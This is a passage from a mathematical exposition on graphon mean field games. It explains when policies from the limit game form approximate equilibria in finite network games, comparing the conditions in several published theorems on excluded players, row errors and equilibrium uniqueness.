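Computing such a policy can reintroduce jumps. In their trading example, Amini and colleagues replace the interval of trading rates from −5 to 5 with 50 evenly spaced values, so the computed action can change only in steps of about 0.2. These steps matter less than a switch between unrelated actions, because the error from a jump in a continuous action is proportional to the jump's size.

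### Optimality at the sampled labels

To show that the limit policy is optimal at every label i/N, and not just at almost every label, Amini and colleagues rely on the continuity of the gain function

R(α) = max over π of C_α(π) − C_α(π^α),

where C_α(π) is the limit payoff of label α when it uses the policy π against the equilibrium aggregates.

Nearby labels have nearly the same aggregates because the graphon is continuous, so C_α(π) varies continuously with both the label and the policy. Its maximum over policies is therefore continuous in α, because the set of possible policies is compact and doesn't depend on α. The second term of R is also continuous, because π^α is Lipschitz in α. So R is continuous, and since it is zero at almost every label, it is zero at every label, including each i/N.

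If the policy jumps, the second term may jump too, and the argument works only between jumps. Suppose that in the protection game, 0.2 is the only label below 0.5 that the policy leaves unprotected. The exposure at this label is 0.425, so R(0.2) = 0.1125, although R is zero everywhere else. One player has this label whenever N is a multiple of five.

Such exceptions are harmless if there are finitely many. Between jumps, R is continuous and hence zero, so at most D players can have a policy that is not optimal in the limit. Their share D/N falls below any p > 0 as N grows. We can also remove these exceptions by giving each jump label the limit of the policies on one side of it. By continuity, that policy is also optimal at the jump label.

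In the two-roads example, R is zero at every label from the start, even though the sampled players all take the same road. R measures gains against the limit population, so the sampled players' choices don't affect it.

### Jumps in the state

A policy may also jump as a player's own state changes. With finitely many states this causes no difficulty, because every function on a finite set is continuous. Games with a continuous state, such as a price or a position, need a separate condition. Saldi and colleagues, in their theorem for identical players, require the policy to be weakly continuous in the state: if states x_n approach x, the average of any continuous function of the action under π(· | x_n) must approach its average under π(· | x). For a deterministic policy, this means that the action must vary continuously with the state.

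A simple game shows what can go wrong with a discontinuous policy. Each player starts on the left or the right with probability 1/2. At the next stage, all players have the same state x, which is the share who started on the left minus 1/2. They then choose between road A, which carries no penalty, and road B, which carries a penalty equal to the share of players who take it.

Suppose every player follows the policy "take A if x ≥ 0 and B if x < 0". In the limit, x = 0, so the whole population takes A. Action B then has zero cost too, so the policy is optimal in every state. In the finite game, x is close to zero but seldom equal to it. If the number of players is odd, x is negative with probability 1/2, and then everyone takes B and incurs a cost of 1. A player that always takes A incurs no cost, so deviating gains it 1/2 on average, however many players there are.

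The states in this game converge to their limit, but the whole limit population is at the threshold, where a tiny difference in state changes the action. If the limit distribution instead puts no mass on the threshold, the share of players on each side of it converges, and the jump causes no error in the limit.

Saldi and colleagues, who work with costs instead of rewards, ensure that the policy is continuous in the state by requiring that exactly one action in each state minimise the current cost plus the expected future cost. Suppose states x_n approach x and the actions come from a compact set. Because costs vary continuously, any limit of the best actions at x_n must be a best action at x. If x has only one best action, the best actions at x_n must converge to it. The condition fails in the example because both roads are free in the limit.

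This condition is very restrictive when there are finitely many actions, because a continuous function from an interval of states to a finite set is constant. The same action would have to be best in every state on the interval. The condition is more useful when actions are continuous and costs are strictly convex in them.

Policies that jump as the label varies are easier to handle, even though Cui and Koeppl make the label a continuous part of the state when they recast the network game as a classical one. Labels are spread evenly over [0, 1] and never change, so players cannot gather at a label where the policy jumps, as they do at x = 0 in the example. If the policy jumps at only finitely many labels, those labels always have zero total mass.

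## Why some players must be excluded and why they are few

### No guarantee can cover everyone

In the limit equilibrium of the game of protection, the players with labels below 0.5 protect themselves at a cost of 0.3125. If 100 of these players lose all their links in a game with N = 10,000 players, each could gain 0.3125 by not protecting itself. But isolating one player changes the cut norm and the operator norm by at most 2/N, so isolating 100 changes either norm by at most 0.02.

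The same thing happens at every N if we isolate √N players. The total change is at most 2/√N, so the networks still converge to 1 − xy and the limit equilibrium stays the same. The number of isolated players grows without bound, and each of them can gain 0.3125. So for any ε below 0.3125, the sampled policies do not form an ε-equilibrium at any N.

There can be any number of isolated players as long as their share of the population tends to zero. If one per cent stayed isolated at every N, the networks would no longer converge to 1 − xy. In the limit, a player with a label below 0.5 has links to at least three quarters of the population, so taking the isolated players as S and everyone as T would give a discrepancy of at least 0.0075 for every N. Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2023), in *Learning Sparse Graphon Mean Field Games*, also exclude a fraction of the players because small subgroups can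 have links that do not fit the graphon, even in the limit.

Choosing a different policy would not help if it still depended only on the label. Suppose an isolated player and an ordinary one both have labels close to 0.2 and protect themselves with probability q. The isolated player could gain 0.3125q. The ordinary player has an exposure of about 0.425, so it could gain about 0.1125(1 − q). For any q, one of the two can gain at least 0.08.

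### The row error and its average

The row error measures how badly a player's own links fit the graphon. Hold every player at its limit distribution, compute player i's aggregate once with its actual links and once with the graphon, and take the difference. For state x at time t, this is

ρ_i(x, t) = | ∫ (W_N(i/N, β) − W(i/N, β)) μ_t^β(x) dβ |.

An isolated player with label 0.2 in the game of protection has a row error of 0.425 for the state "unprotected" at time 1.

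Nothing in that game is random once the network is fixed. The row error for "unprotected" at time 1 bounds how much a player can gain by deviating, up to an error of 1/N from the jump in the policy. A protected player can gain only if its exposure in the finite game is below 0.3125, but its exposure in the limit is above 0.3125, so its gain cannot exceed the difference between the two exposures. The same holds for unprotected players with the inequalities reversed.

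Cui and Koeppl's convergence assumption controls the average row error. To see how, we first replace the row W(i/N, β) with the average of W(α, β) over all α in player i's piece of the interval. If W is Lipschitz, this changes the aggregate by at most L_W/N. W_N is constant on the piece, so it needs no such replacement. Averaging over the players now turns the pieces into an integral over all labels:

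(1/N) Σ_i ρ_i(x, t) ≤ ∫ | ∫ (W_N(α, β) − W(α, β)) μ_t^β(x) dβ | dα + L_W/N.

The probability μ_t^β(x) lies between 0 and 1, so it is one of the functions g in the definition of the operator norm. The average row error is therefore at most ‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} + L_W/N, which tends to zero.

We must replace the row because a single row has zero area, so changing W on finitely many rows does not change the norm. A player whose label corresponds to one of those rows would then have a policy designed for the wrong neighbourhood. Lipschitz continuity prevents this by keeping nearby rows similar.

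### From a small average to a small number of players

If the average row error is d, at most a fraction d/ε of the players can have a row error of ε or more, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average above d. Amini and colleagues call this step Markov's inequality, while Cui and Koeppl prove it by contradiction. If the average is 0.001, for example, at most 2 per cent of players can have a row error of 0.05 or more, which is at most 200 players in a population of 10,000.

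The bound can be close to the actual number of players with large row errors. Suppose the 100 isolated players have labels spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and everyone else's links fit the graphon. The isolated players' row errors average about 0.406, so the average over the whole population is about 0.0041. By Markov's inequality, at most 130 players can have a row error of 0.3125 or more, and the actual number is 100.

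For a given average d, a stricter tolerance ε means excluding more players. If d = 0.001, a tolerance of 0.1 excludes at most 1 per cent of players, and a tolerance of 0.01 excludes at most 10 per cent. In general, the excluded share is at most d/ε. Setting ε = √d makes the tolerance and this bound both equal to √d, about 0.032 here, and both tend to zero as the networks converge. Other choices also work, such as ε = d^(1/4), which lowers the bound on the excluded share to d^(3/4) but makes the tolerance shrink more slowly.

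Every split excludes some players unless d is smaller than ε/N. With 10,000 players, an average row error of 0.00004 could mean that every player has that error, or that one player has an error of 0.4 and the rest have none.

We can also apply the inequality directly to the gains. *Graphon Mean Field Game of mutual holding* (2026) bounds each player's gain from deviation and proves that the average of these bounds tends to zero. When that average is 0.001, at most 2 per cent of the players can gain 0.05 or more.

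### Every state, every time, every source of error

A player's row error can be small at one time and large at another. In the game of protection, a player with label 0.6 should have links to 70 per cent of the population, and 27.5 per cent of the population should be neighbours who stay unprotected. Suppose it has the right number of links but to the wrong players. It is linked to everyone who will stay unprotected, and to only 20 per cent of the population from the protected half. At time 0 no player is protected yet, so only the number of links matters and the row error is zero. At time 1 the player's exposure is 0.5 instead of 0.275, and it could gain 0.1875 by protecting itself.

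The guarantee therefore applies only to players whose row errors are small for every state at every time. Each combination of state and time has its own set of acceptable players, and we keep only the players who belong to all of these sets. In the worst case, every set leaves out different players, and the excluded shares add up. With two states and 50 decision times there are 100 sets, so to exclude at most 5 per cent of the players overall, each set may leave out 0.05 per cent, which is 5 players in 10,000. An isolated player is usually left out of many sets at once but counts only once towards the total.

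Cui and Koeppl organise the proof by induction over time, and at each time they intersect three sets. One leaves out players at jumps in the graphon, another leaves out players with large row errors, and the last leaves out players whose own state distribution may already have drifted from the limit. Each may omit a little less than p/3 of the players. (It has to be a little less because each number of omitted players is rounded up. With p = 0.05 and 100 players, three sets that each omit 1.6 per cent could leave out six players in total, one too many.)

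The players whose state may have drifted are those excluded at earlier times, so the allowance is divided by three again at each step back in time. For the last of 50 decision times, the share left for row errors at time 0 is about p/3⁵⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²⁶ for p = 0.05. Any positive share is enough to prove that a suitable N′ exists, but an estimate of N′ based on this division would be far too large to be useful.

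Amini and colleagues take the maximum of the row errors over time, so a single set covers all decision times. They still divide the allowance at each step of their induction over time, and finally intersect 2T + 1 sets, each with a share of p/(2T + 1). Of these sets, T + 1 are for the distribution of a player's state, including at the final time, and T are for the joint distribution of the player's state and aggregate.

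None of this division is necessary, because a player whose row errors are small at all times never has to be excluded later. Add up each player's row errors over all s states and T times, and exclude the players for whom the total is at least ε′. By Markov's inequality, their share is at most

s T (‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} + L_W/N) / ε′.

For everybody else, the aggregates at every time are within ε′ + η_N of their limits on average, where η_N is the error from the population's random fluctuations and from the deviator's influence on it. This η_N tends to zero and is the same for all players, so it excludes nobody. The payoff comparison then bounds the gain from deviation by K(ε′ + η_N), with

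K = 2T L_r + M L_P T(T − 1).

To guarantee a gain of at most ε, we can choose ε′ = ε/(2K) and then take N large enough that η_N is at most ε/(2K) and the excluded share is at most p.

### Choosing the players before the deviation

The row error depends on the network, the graphon and the limit distributions, but not on the deviating player's policy. The same players therefore remain acceptable whatever deviation they consider.

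This order matters because an (ε, p)-equilibrium requires a single set of players who cannot gain more than ε from any deviation. The row error provides such a set. Knowing only that each deviation is unprofitable for 98 per cent of the players would not be enough. With 50 possible deviations, a different 2 per cent could profit from each one, and every player would then have a profitable deviation.

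The row errors don't depend on how the game unfolds, so anyone who knows the network and has solved the limit game can compute them in advance. The error for a given player, state and time is the sum of the neighbours' limit probabilities divided by N, minus the corresponding entry of the limit aggregate. Computing these errors shows which players have large ones, whereas Markov's inequality only bounds how many such players there are.

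The excluded players can change with the background policy, because the policy affects the limit distributions. Amini and colleagues prove that one N₀ works for all background policies with the same Lipschitz constant, but the set of excluded players must be allowed to differ between policies. In a network where a coin toss decides each link, suppose the infected players are exactly the neighbours of one player. That player's infected aggregate is about 1/2, whereas the value predicted from the graphon is 1/4. The player could be anyone, so every player has a large row error for some distribution of the population, but for any given distribution only a small share of players do.

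### Graphons with blocks

Suppose a population consists of two communities of equal size, with a link density of 0.8 inside each and 0.2 between them. The graphon then jumps at label 0.5. With 101 players, the jump falls inside player 51's piece of the interval. That player's label, 51/101, lies in the second community, so the player gets the policy for that community. If the player belongs to the first community, this policy may work badly for them. For example, when everyone in the first community is infected and nobody in the second is, the player's infected aggregate is about 0.4, while the graphon gives 0.1 at the player's label.

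Such a mismatch can affect only players whose pieces contain a border. Every other player's piece lies within one community, where the graphon is Lipschitz, so the row can be replaced as before. W also jumps as β crosses a border, but this does not matter because the replacement compares two rows at the same β. With Q communities, Cui and Koeppl therefore exclude at most Q further players. For ten communities among 10,000 players, this is at most 0.1 per cent of the population, and the share tends to zero as N grows.

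Amini and colleagues assume a continuous graphon in their theorem on finite games, which rules out blocks. One graphon in their numerical example is a star, in which a hub of 20 per cent of the traders is linked to everyone outside the hub and there are no other links. The theorem does not cover the star, but the border between the hub and the other traders, at label 0.2, could disturb the row error of only one player.

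Some jumps in a graphon don't require any players to be excluded. For example, the graphon that equals 1 when x + y ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise jumps along a diagonal, so it can't be divided into finitely many blocks on which it is Lipschitz. But the rows of two labels at distance h differ only on an interval of length h, so replacing a player's row with the average over its piece changes the player's aggregate by at most 1/N, as it would for a Lipschitz graphon. This step in the proof only requires neighbouring rows to be close on average over β.

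### What the excluded players can do to the others

If the excluded players make up a share p of the population, their choices can directly shift any entry of another player's aggregate by at most p, even if they coordinate. The absolute values of these shifts add up to at most 2p across all entries.

In games with several stages, the players they influence go on to influence others. The estimate for a single deviator carries over with p in place of 1/N, so the excluded players change the aggregates at time t by at most 2(1 + L_P)^t p on average. For the remaining players we simply add this to the other errors in their aggregates. Their gain from deviation is then at most

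K(ε′ + η_N + 2(1 + L_P)^{T−1} p),

which is still small if p is small enough for the given number of stages.

In the protection game, we can eliminate the exceptions by changing the excluded players' policies. The other players keep their sampled policies, and the excluded players play a game among themselves. This game has finitely many players who each make one choice, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly with randomised choices. If the excluded players adopt it, none of them can gain by deviating. Every other player's exposure changes by at most p, so nobody in the population can gain more than ε + p. The 100 isolated players would all go unprotected, which affects nobody else because they have no neighbours. The repaired policies depend on the actual network, not just on labels. In longer games the repair may fail, because the excluded players might have no equilibrium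 in own-state policies.

### Random networks seldom need exceptions

The example includes isolated players by construction. When links form independently with probabilities given by the graphon, players with such unusual neighbourhoods are extremely unlikely in a large population.

Fix the labels at i/N, and link players i and j with probability W(i/N, j/N), independently for each pair. Let m_j be the average of μ_t^β(x) over player j's piece. With the population at its limit distributions, entry x of player i's aggregate is (1/N) Σ_j ξ_ij m_j. The sampling error is the difference between this and its expected value:

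(1/N) Σ_{j≠i} (ξ_ij − W(i/N, j/N)) m_j.

The terms in the sum are independent, and each varies within an interval of length at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such a sum strays far from its mean. Here it gives

Pr(sampling error of player i ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−2N r²).

For 10,000 players and r = 0.03, the exponent is −18 and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The probability that at least one player has an error this large is at most the sum of the players' individual probabilities, which is about 0.0003. This last step, the union bound, holds even though the players' errors are not quite independent, since the link between i and j appears in both players' rows.

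Sampling error makes up nearly all of the row error. The rest comes from replacing an integral over labels with a sum over players and from the missing link between a player and itself. These two sources together add at most (L_W + 1)/N, which is 0.0002 for the graphon 1 − xy.

The calculation covers one entry of the aggregate at one time. With two states and 50 times, each player has 100 entries, and the bound on the probability rises to about 0.03. Raising r from 0.03 to 0.034 lowers the bound below 0.0002. The calculation works only if the limit distributions don't depend on the network, which is true because they come from the graphon alone.

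Markov's inequality gives a weaker bound than Hoeffding's. In a coin-toss network of 10,000 players, the operator norm of W_N − W can be as large as about 0.01. If the average row error were 0.01, Markov's inequality would guarantee only that at most a third of the players have errors above 0.03. The operator norm covers every function g and does not show how the error is spread among the players, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses the independence of each player's links.

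In the game of protection, the actual errors are even smaller. With 10,000 players, the exposure of a player near the threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.0034 across networks. A player gains by deviating only if the error in its exposure outweighs its preference for the prescribed action in the mean-field limit, which is 0.375 · |α − 0.5|. By a normal approximation, about 72 players on average can gain, all close to the threshold, and the largest gain is typically about 0.008.

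As N grows, the exceptions disappear. Let r = √(1.5 ln N / N), which tends to zero. The probability that any player has a sampling error above r for any state at any time is then at most 2sT/N². These bounds have a finite sum over N, so with probability 1 only finitely many networks in the sequence contain such a player. For almost every sequence of random networks, the sampled policies therefore form an ordinary ε-equilibrium, with p = 0, once N is large enough. Theorems that assume the rows converge uniformly, such as those of Caines and Huang in their setting, rule out exceptions by assumption.

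The argument also works if the labels are random and each player uses the limit policy at its own label. Given player i's label, the products ξ_ij μ_t^{α_j}(x) are independent for different j, lie between 0 and 1, and have the limit aggregate as their mean. Cui and Koeppl generated the networks for their simulations this way and excluded no players when they compared payoffs. With at most 100 players, however, Hoeffding's inequality only rules out row errors above roughly 0.2.

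The links must be independent. In the network where each newcomer picks an existing node and links to every node older than that one, a single random choice determines all of the newcomer's links, so a larger population doesn't average out the differences between newcomers. In sparse networks, a player with only a few links has a noisy neighbourhood even when those links are independent.

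## Guarantees for every player, for the average player and for the equilibria themselves

Cui and Koeppl's theorem leaves out a small share of the players. The guarantee extends to every player under stronger assumptions on the network, and much weaker assumptions are enough to bound the players' average gain from deviation. Neither result establishes that the finite game has an exact equilibrium close to the sampled policies, which requires different kinds of conditions.

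### From averages to fractions and back

Players on a network are not interchangeable, so Lacker and Soret describe a set of policies by a list of gains, ε_1, …, ε_N, one for each player. By Markov's inequality, if the average gain tends to zero, the policies form an (ε, p)-equilibrium for any ε and p once N is large enough.

The converse holds if gains have a common bound. When no reward exceeds M in absolute value, no player can gain more than 2MT over T stages, so the average gain in an (ε, p)-equilibrium is at most ε + 2MTp. In the game of protection, no player can gain more than 0.6875, so a (0.01, 0.02)-equilibrium has an average gain of at most 0.024. The two kinds of guarantee are therefore equivalent in the limit for games with bounded rewards, but this equivalence can fail when rewards are unbounded. If one player in each N-player game could gain N, the share of exceptional players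 would be 1/N, but the average gain would be at least 1 for every N.

A guarantee for every player is stronger than either, since a small average can hide one player with a large gain.

### A condition on every row

In the game of Caines and Huang, a cluster of players occupies each of M nodes, and nodes i and j have a weight g_ij between 0 and 1. All members of a cluster share the same weights. A player at node i responds to the average over its own cluster and to a network aggregate, (1/M) Σ_j g_ij m_j, where m_j is the distribution of states in cluster j. The networks must satisfy

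max over i of Σ_j | g_ij/M − ∫ over I_j of W(x_i, β) dβ | → 0,

where I_j is node j's piece of [0, 1] and x_i is the midpoint of node i's piece.

Under this condition, no players have to be excluded. If every cluster is held at its limit distribution, the error in an entry of node i's aggregate is a sum over j of the differences inside the absolute value signs, each multiplied by a probability. The limit distribution also varies slightly within each piece, but this error vanishes as the pieces shrink. The error at node i is therefore at most the sum in the condition, and because the condition takes the maximum over i, the error is small at every node. The cut norm controls only the average over i, so Cui and Koeppl have to leave some players out at this step.

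The weights g_ij = 1 − ij/M² satisfy the condition for the graphon 1 − xy, since the largest sum is 0.75/M. If, at every M, one node with a label near 0.2 has no links, its sum stays at about 0.9 and the condition fails.

The condition also fails for networks that have no unusual players. In a coin-toss network every g_ij is 0 or 1 while the graphon is 1/2, so each term is 1/(2M) and the sum is 1/2 for every M. Extra and missing links do not cancel, just as they do not in the average of |W_N − W|. A network whose weights are all 0 or 1 can satisfy the condition only if the graphon is also 0 or 1 almost everywhere, as when players are linked exactly if x + y ≤ 1. Yet for almost every sequence of coin-toss networks, the sampled policies form an ε-equilibrium for everyone once N is large. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and it suits networks whose weights measure the intensity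 of contact, such as the volume of travel between cities.

The clusters must also grow, because players respond separately to their own cluster. Suppose there are 100 clusters of 100 players, and each player is infected independently with probability 1/2. The infected share of a player's own cluster has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for the whole population. One deviator can also shift its own cluster's average by 0.01. In the proof, the error from random fluctuations is at most a constant divided by the square root of the smallest cluster's size. If players did not respond separately to their own cluster, the same estimates would work with one player per node.

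Under these conditions, Caines and Huang prove that no player in any cluster can reduce its expected cost by more than ε by deviating alone, and that ε tends to zero. A player that deviates may observe the states of all players, provided that its action is a Lipschitz function of them. The theorem also requires each player to have a unique optimal action that varies smoothly with its state, and a contraction condition that makes the limit equilibrium unique. This last condition is easier to satisfy when the interaction is weak or the horizon is short.

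### Random labels

Lacker and Soret assume much less about the network. Links can have any non-negative weights and can be directed, as when a celebrity influences a fan but not vice versa. The graphon need not be symmetric, bounded or continuous. Player i draws its label at random from its piece of the interval and uses the limit policy at that label.

The networks don't even have to converge in cut norm. For each fixed bounded function g, the average error

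∫ | ∫ (W_N(α, β) − W(α, β)) g(β) dβ | dα

must tend to zero. This is convergence in the strong operator topology. Convergence in cut norm requires the error to vanish for all g with |g| ≤ 1 at the same rate. The network that links every odd-numbered player to every even-numbered one fails that test but converges to the constant graphon 1/2 in the weaker sense, because for any fixed g, each player's links pick up about half of the integral of g. This is enough for Lacker and Soret because the network in their model doesn't affect how players move. The other players' states are independent, and their distributions don't depend on the network.

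A second assumption concerns the weights ξ_ij:

(1/N³) Σ_i Σ_j ξ_ij² → 0.

If the states are independent, the variance of any entry of player i's aggregate is at most (1/4N²) Σ_j ξ_ij². The average of this bound over the players is a quarter of the expression above, so the assumption makes the aggregates nearly deterministic for most players. For unweighted networks, the expression is at most 1/N. If each player put a weight of N on a single partner, the expression would equal 1 for every N, and each aggregate would depend on only that partner's state.

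With these two assumptions and a mild condition on the starting states, the expected average gain from deviation tends to zero, where the expectation includes the random choice of labels. Equivalently, if we draw the labels and then a player at random, that player's gain tends to zero in probability. Some players may still have large gains, and for a few unlucky choices of labels, most players may.

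The average gain tends to zero uniformly over almost all choices of labels under two continuity conditions. The first is that the rows W(α, ·) vary continuously with α, in the sense that ∫ W(α, β) h(β) dβ is continuous in α for every continuous h. The second is that the distribution of a player's path under the optimal policy varies continuously with the player's label. Lacker and Soret show that the first condition implies the second if the starting distribution is continuous in the label, actions form a compact convex set, the noise is constant, the drift is affine in the action, and the running reward is strictly concave in the action.

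The two-roads game shows why the requirement on paths matters. Some set A of total length 1/2 contains part, but not all, of every interval. Suppose players with labels in A take one road and everyone else takes the other. This is a limit equilibrium. With 10,000 players and random labels, the split is nearly even, and a player can typically gain about 0.01 or less by switching. But every piece of the interval contains labels from A, so there is a tiny positive probability that all N labels fall in A. Everyone then takes the same road, and each player could gain almost 1 by switching. A statement about almost every choice of labels must cover this case, so it fails here even though the graphon is constant.

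Even with continuity, the guarantee covers only the average player, because the network can still contain isolated players. To cover everyone, Lacker and Soret generate the weights from the graphon. They draw labels u_1, u_2, … independently, set ξ_ij = W(u_i, u_j), and let player i use the policy at u_i. For almost every sequence of labels, the largest gain among the N players then tends to zero. The graphon must be bounded but need not be continuous. No player can have unusual weights, because the graphon determines each weight exactly, and a player's aggregate is an average over independently drawn neighbours.

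When every player has the same total weight, players don't need labels because they can all use the single policy of a classical mean-field equilibrium. Lacker and Soret conclude that the classical approximation still works on average for dense, approximately regular networks.

### Random labels in discrete time

*Graphon Mean Field Games with a Representative Player* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works in discrete time and lets the neighbourhood aggregate affect transitions as well as rewards, so its theorem also covers epidemics. Players have states in a Euclidean space and choose actions from a compact set. The limit game follows one representative player with a uniformly random label, as in Lacker and Soret's formulation.

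The networks must satisfy the same two assumptions, convergence in the strong operator topology and the condition on squared weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that these implicitly require dense networks. Rewards must be bounded and continuous, and transition probabilities must be continuous. The starting distributions and transitions must not let probability escape to infinity, which holds automatically if all states lie in a bounded region. When each player draws its label at random from its own piece, the expected average gain from deviating tends to zero, even for deviators who see everyone's state.

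Unlike Cui and Koeppl's theorem, this one needs no Lipschitz conditions and no regularity of the policy in the label. Zhou and colleagues also prove, without assuming a continuous graphon, that an equilibrium with an own-state policy for each label exists. Their approximation theorem applies directly to that policy, which closes the gap between existence and approximation in Cui and Koeppl's results.

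The choice of labels adds a source of randomness. Suppose the expected average gain is 0.0001. By Markov's inequality, the average gain is then below 0.01 with probability at least 0.99 over the choice of labels. For any such choice, fewer than 10 per cent of the players can gain 0.1 or more. At least one choice of labels gives an average gain no larger than the expected value, but the theorem does not identify it.

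The main assumptions and conclusions compare as follows.

| Theorem | Networks | Other main conditions | Whose gain tends to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Koeppl | Converge in cut norm | Lipschitz game and graphon; policy with finitely many jumps | All but a small share of players |
| Caines and Huang | Every row converges; clusters grow | Smooth, unique optimal actions; contraction | Every player |
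| Lacker and Soret, general graphon | Converge in the strong operator topology; squared weights small | Network affects rewards only; random labels | The average player |
| Lacker and Soret, continuous rows | As for a general graphon | Optimal paths continuous in the label | The average player, for almost every choice of labels |
| Lacker and Soret, sampled weights | Weights equal to W(u_i, u_j) | Bounded graphon | Every player |
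| Zhou and colleagues | As for a general graphon | Continuous rewards and transitions; random labels | The average player |

### Explicit solutions and common noise

So far, chance has affected each player separately. An interest rate or a government policy affects all players at once, and its influence on the aggregates doesn't shrink as the population grows. Xu, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, study such a game in continuous time, again with clusters at the nodes. A player's state x changes according to

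dx = (Ax + Bu + Dz) dt + Σ dw + Σ_0 dW⁰,

where u is its action, z is its network average of the others' states, w is its own noise and W⁰ is the common noise. The player pays Q(x − H(z + η))² + Ru² per unit of time, and a similar final cost, so it tries to keep its state close to a target that depends on its neighbours. The remaining letters are constants.

In the limit, z is still random, but it depends only on the common noise. Given the path of W⁰, the players' own noises average out as before. Because the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the optimal action has an explicit form,

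u = −(B/2R)(f_t x + g_t^α).

The function f_t solves an ordinary differential equation that is the same for all players. The term g_t^α contains everything that depends on the network and the common noise, so a player needs to observe only its own state and the common noise.

Finding g_t^α would normally require one system of equations for each label. Xu and colleagues assume that the graphon has finite rank. This means that finitely many functions φ_1, …, φ_d, with non-zero eigenvalues λ_l, satisfy

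∫ W(α, β) φ_l(β) dβ = λ_l φ_l(α)

and together determine W. The network average then splits into z_t^α = Σ_l z_t^l φ_l(α), and each component has its own small system of equations. A constant graphon has rank 1 and the graphon 1 − xy has rank 2. A population of Q communities has rank at most Q, however many players it contains. The uniform attachment graphon 1 − max(x, y) has infinite rank, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

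For the finite game, each player uses the average of g_t^α over its node's piece of the interval. Averaging avoids the problem of a policy that happens to be bad at the sampled labels, since changing g on a set of length zero has no effect. The proof compares a player's actual surroundings with the limit through

δ = E² + E′² + 1/(size of the smallest cluster).

Here E is the largest row error of the network, similar to Caines and Huang's, and E′ is the average error in the expected starting states. At every node, the mean squared difference between the actual and the limit network average is at most a constant times δ. The squared terms in the costs change by at most a constant times √δ, which is about 0.017 when E = E′ = 0.01 and clusters have 10,000 players. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies form an ε-equilibrium for every player. Quadratic costs are unbounded, so a bound for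 most players would not have controlled the average. However, their row condition excludes coin-toss networks, as Caines and Huang's does.

### Groups of three or more

In the model of Cui and colleagues, when players interact in groups of three, player i's aggregate is a distribution over pairs of states. Its entry for (x, y) is 1/N² times the number of ordered pairs (j, k) that form a group with i and have j in state x and k in state y.

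Suppose a player believes a rumour only after hearing it from both other members of a three-person group. If both companions are informed in half of the player's groups and neither is informed in the other half, then half of the groups can convince the player. If exactly one companion is informed in every group, no group can convince the player. Half of the player's companions are informed either way, so an aggregate based on pairs would be the same in both cases.

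The limit of such a structure is a hypergraphon. For groups of three, it depends on the three players' labels and on one further coordinate for each pair among them. For example, suppose a coin is tossed for every pair of players, and three players form a group if the coins for all three of their pairs show heads. The density of groups is 1/8, the same as if every three players formed a group independently with probability 1/8. But with the coins, two players whose coin shows tails share no groups, whereas with independent groups nearly every pair shares many. The pair coordinates record this structure, and the corresponding cut norm tests for it using functions of pairs as well as of single players. In the limit game, players' states depend only on their own labels, so the pair coordinates average out in the aggregates.

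One player belongs to at most 2N of the N² ordered pairs, so its weight in any other player's aggregate is at most 2/N, and the argument about deviators still applies. Cui and colleagues allow for exceptional players for the same reason as in ordinary networks. They mention that a stronger form of convergence could remove these exceptions, but they consider it hard to motivate from graph theory.

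### Near-optimal but far from equilibrium

Even if policies are nearly optimal for every player, they may not be close to an exact equilibrium. An earlier example with two actions showed this, and it can also happen when payoffs are smooth and concave. Suppose N players are all linked to one another, and each chooses a number a_i between 0 and 1 and receives −(a_i − Z_i)²/2, where Z_i is the sum of the others' numbers divided by N. Each player then does best by matching Z_i.

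In the limit, any common number is an equilibrium. If all players choose 1 in the finite game, each has an aggregate of 1 − 1/N and could gain 1/(2N²) by switching to 1 − 1/N. For 100 players, this gain is 0.00005. But the only exact equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. There, a_i = Z_i for every player, and adding these equations gives S = (1 − 1/N)S for the sum S of all the numbers, so S = 0. When all players choose the same positive number, each gains by going slightly lower, and these small reductions add up to the full distance from 1 to 0.

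Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, give a condition that prevents this. They want to know how a planner with a limited budget should alter players' incentives, and for that it helps if each set of incentives leads to a single equilibrium. A player's payoff depends on its own actions over time, on the network aggregate of the others' actions and on its individual characteristics. It must be strongly concave in the player's own actions, with constant α_U. The slope of the payoff with respect to those actions must change by at most ℓ_U times any change in the aggregate. Let λ_1 be the largest eigenvalue of the graphon. If

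ℓ_U λ_1 < α_U,

the limit game has exactly one equilibrium. A finite network satisfies the corresponding condition if the inequality holds with the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, divided by N, in place of λ_1.

If the players' actions change by h in root mean square, the aggregates change by at most λ_1 h. Best replies then change by at most ℓ_U/α_U times as much, which is q h with q = ℓ_U λ_1/α_U. When q < 1, the changes shrink with each round of replies, and the actions converge to a single equilibrium. The value of λ_1 is p for a constant graphon p, about 0.774 for the graphon 1 − xy and about 0.405 for the uniform attachment graphon. No graphon has an eigenvalue above 1, so ℓ_U < α_U ensures q < 1 for every network.

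In the matching game, α_U and ℓ_U are both 1. On the complete network, λ_1 = 1, so the condition narrowly fails, and the limit has infinitely many equilibria. On a coin-toss network, λ_1 = 1/2, and the only limit equilibrium is 0. If everyone on the coin-toss network chose 1, the aggregates would be close to 1/2 and a player could gain about 1/8 by switching, so these choices would no longer be nearly optimal.

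The same two constants turn near-optimality into closeness. Suppose the average gain from deviation in a finite game is d. By strong concavity, a player who could gain ε_i is within √(2ε_i/α_U) of its best reply. In root mean square, the players are therefore within √(2d/α_U) of their best replies. Those best replies are at most q times as far from the exact equilibrium as the players' current actions are, where q now uses the finite network's eigenvalue. The distance from the current actions to the exact equilibrium is then at most

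√(2d/α_U) / (1 − q).

With α_U = 1, q = 1/2 and an average gain of 0.0002, the distance is at most 0.04. For the matching game on the complete network, q = 1 − 1/N and d = 1/(2N²), so the bound equals 1, which is exactly the distance between everyone choosing 1 and everyone choosing 0. These distance bounds require only a bound on the average gain, not a guarantee for every player.

Neuman and Tuschmann prove convergence of the equilibria directly. If the networks converge in cut norm, the players' characteristics converge too, and all players choose from the same bounded set of actions, then every sufficiently large finite game has a unique equilibrium. Its root-mean-square distance from the limit equilibrium is at most

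C √‖W_N − W‖_□ + C′ × (error in the players' characteristics), with C = √8 ℓ_U M/(α_U − ℓ_U λ_1),

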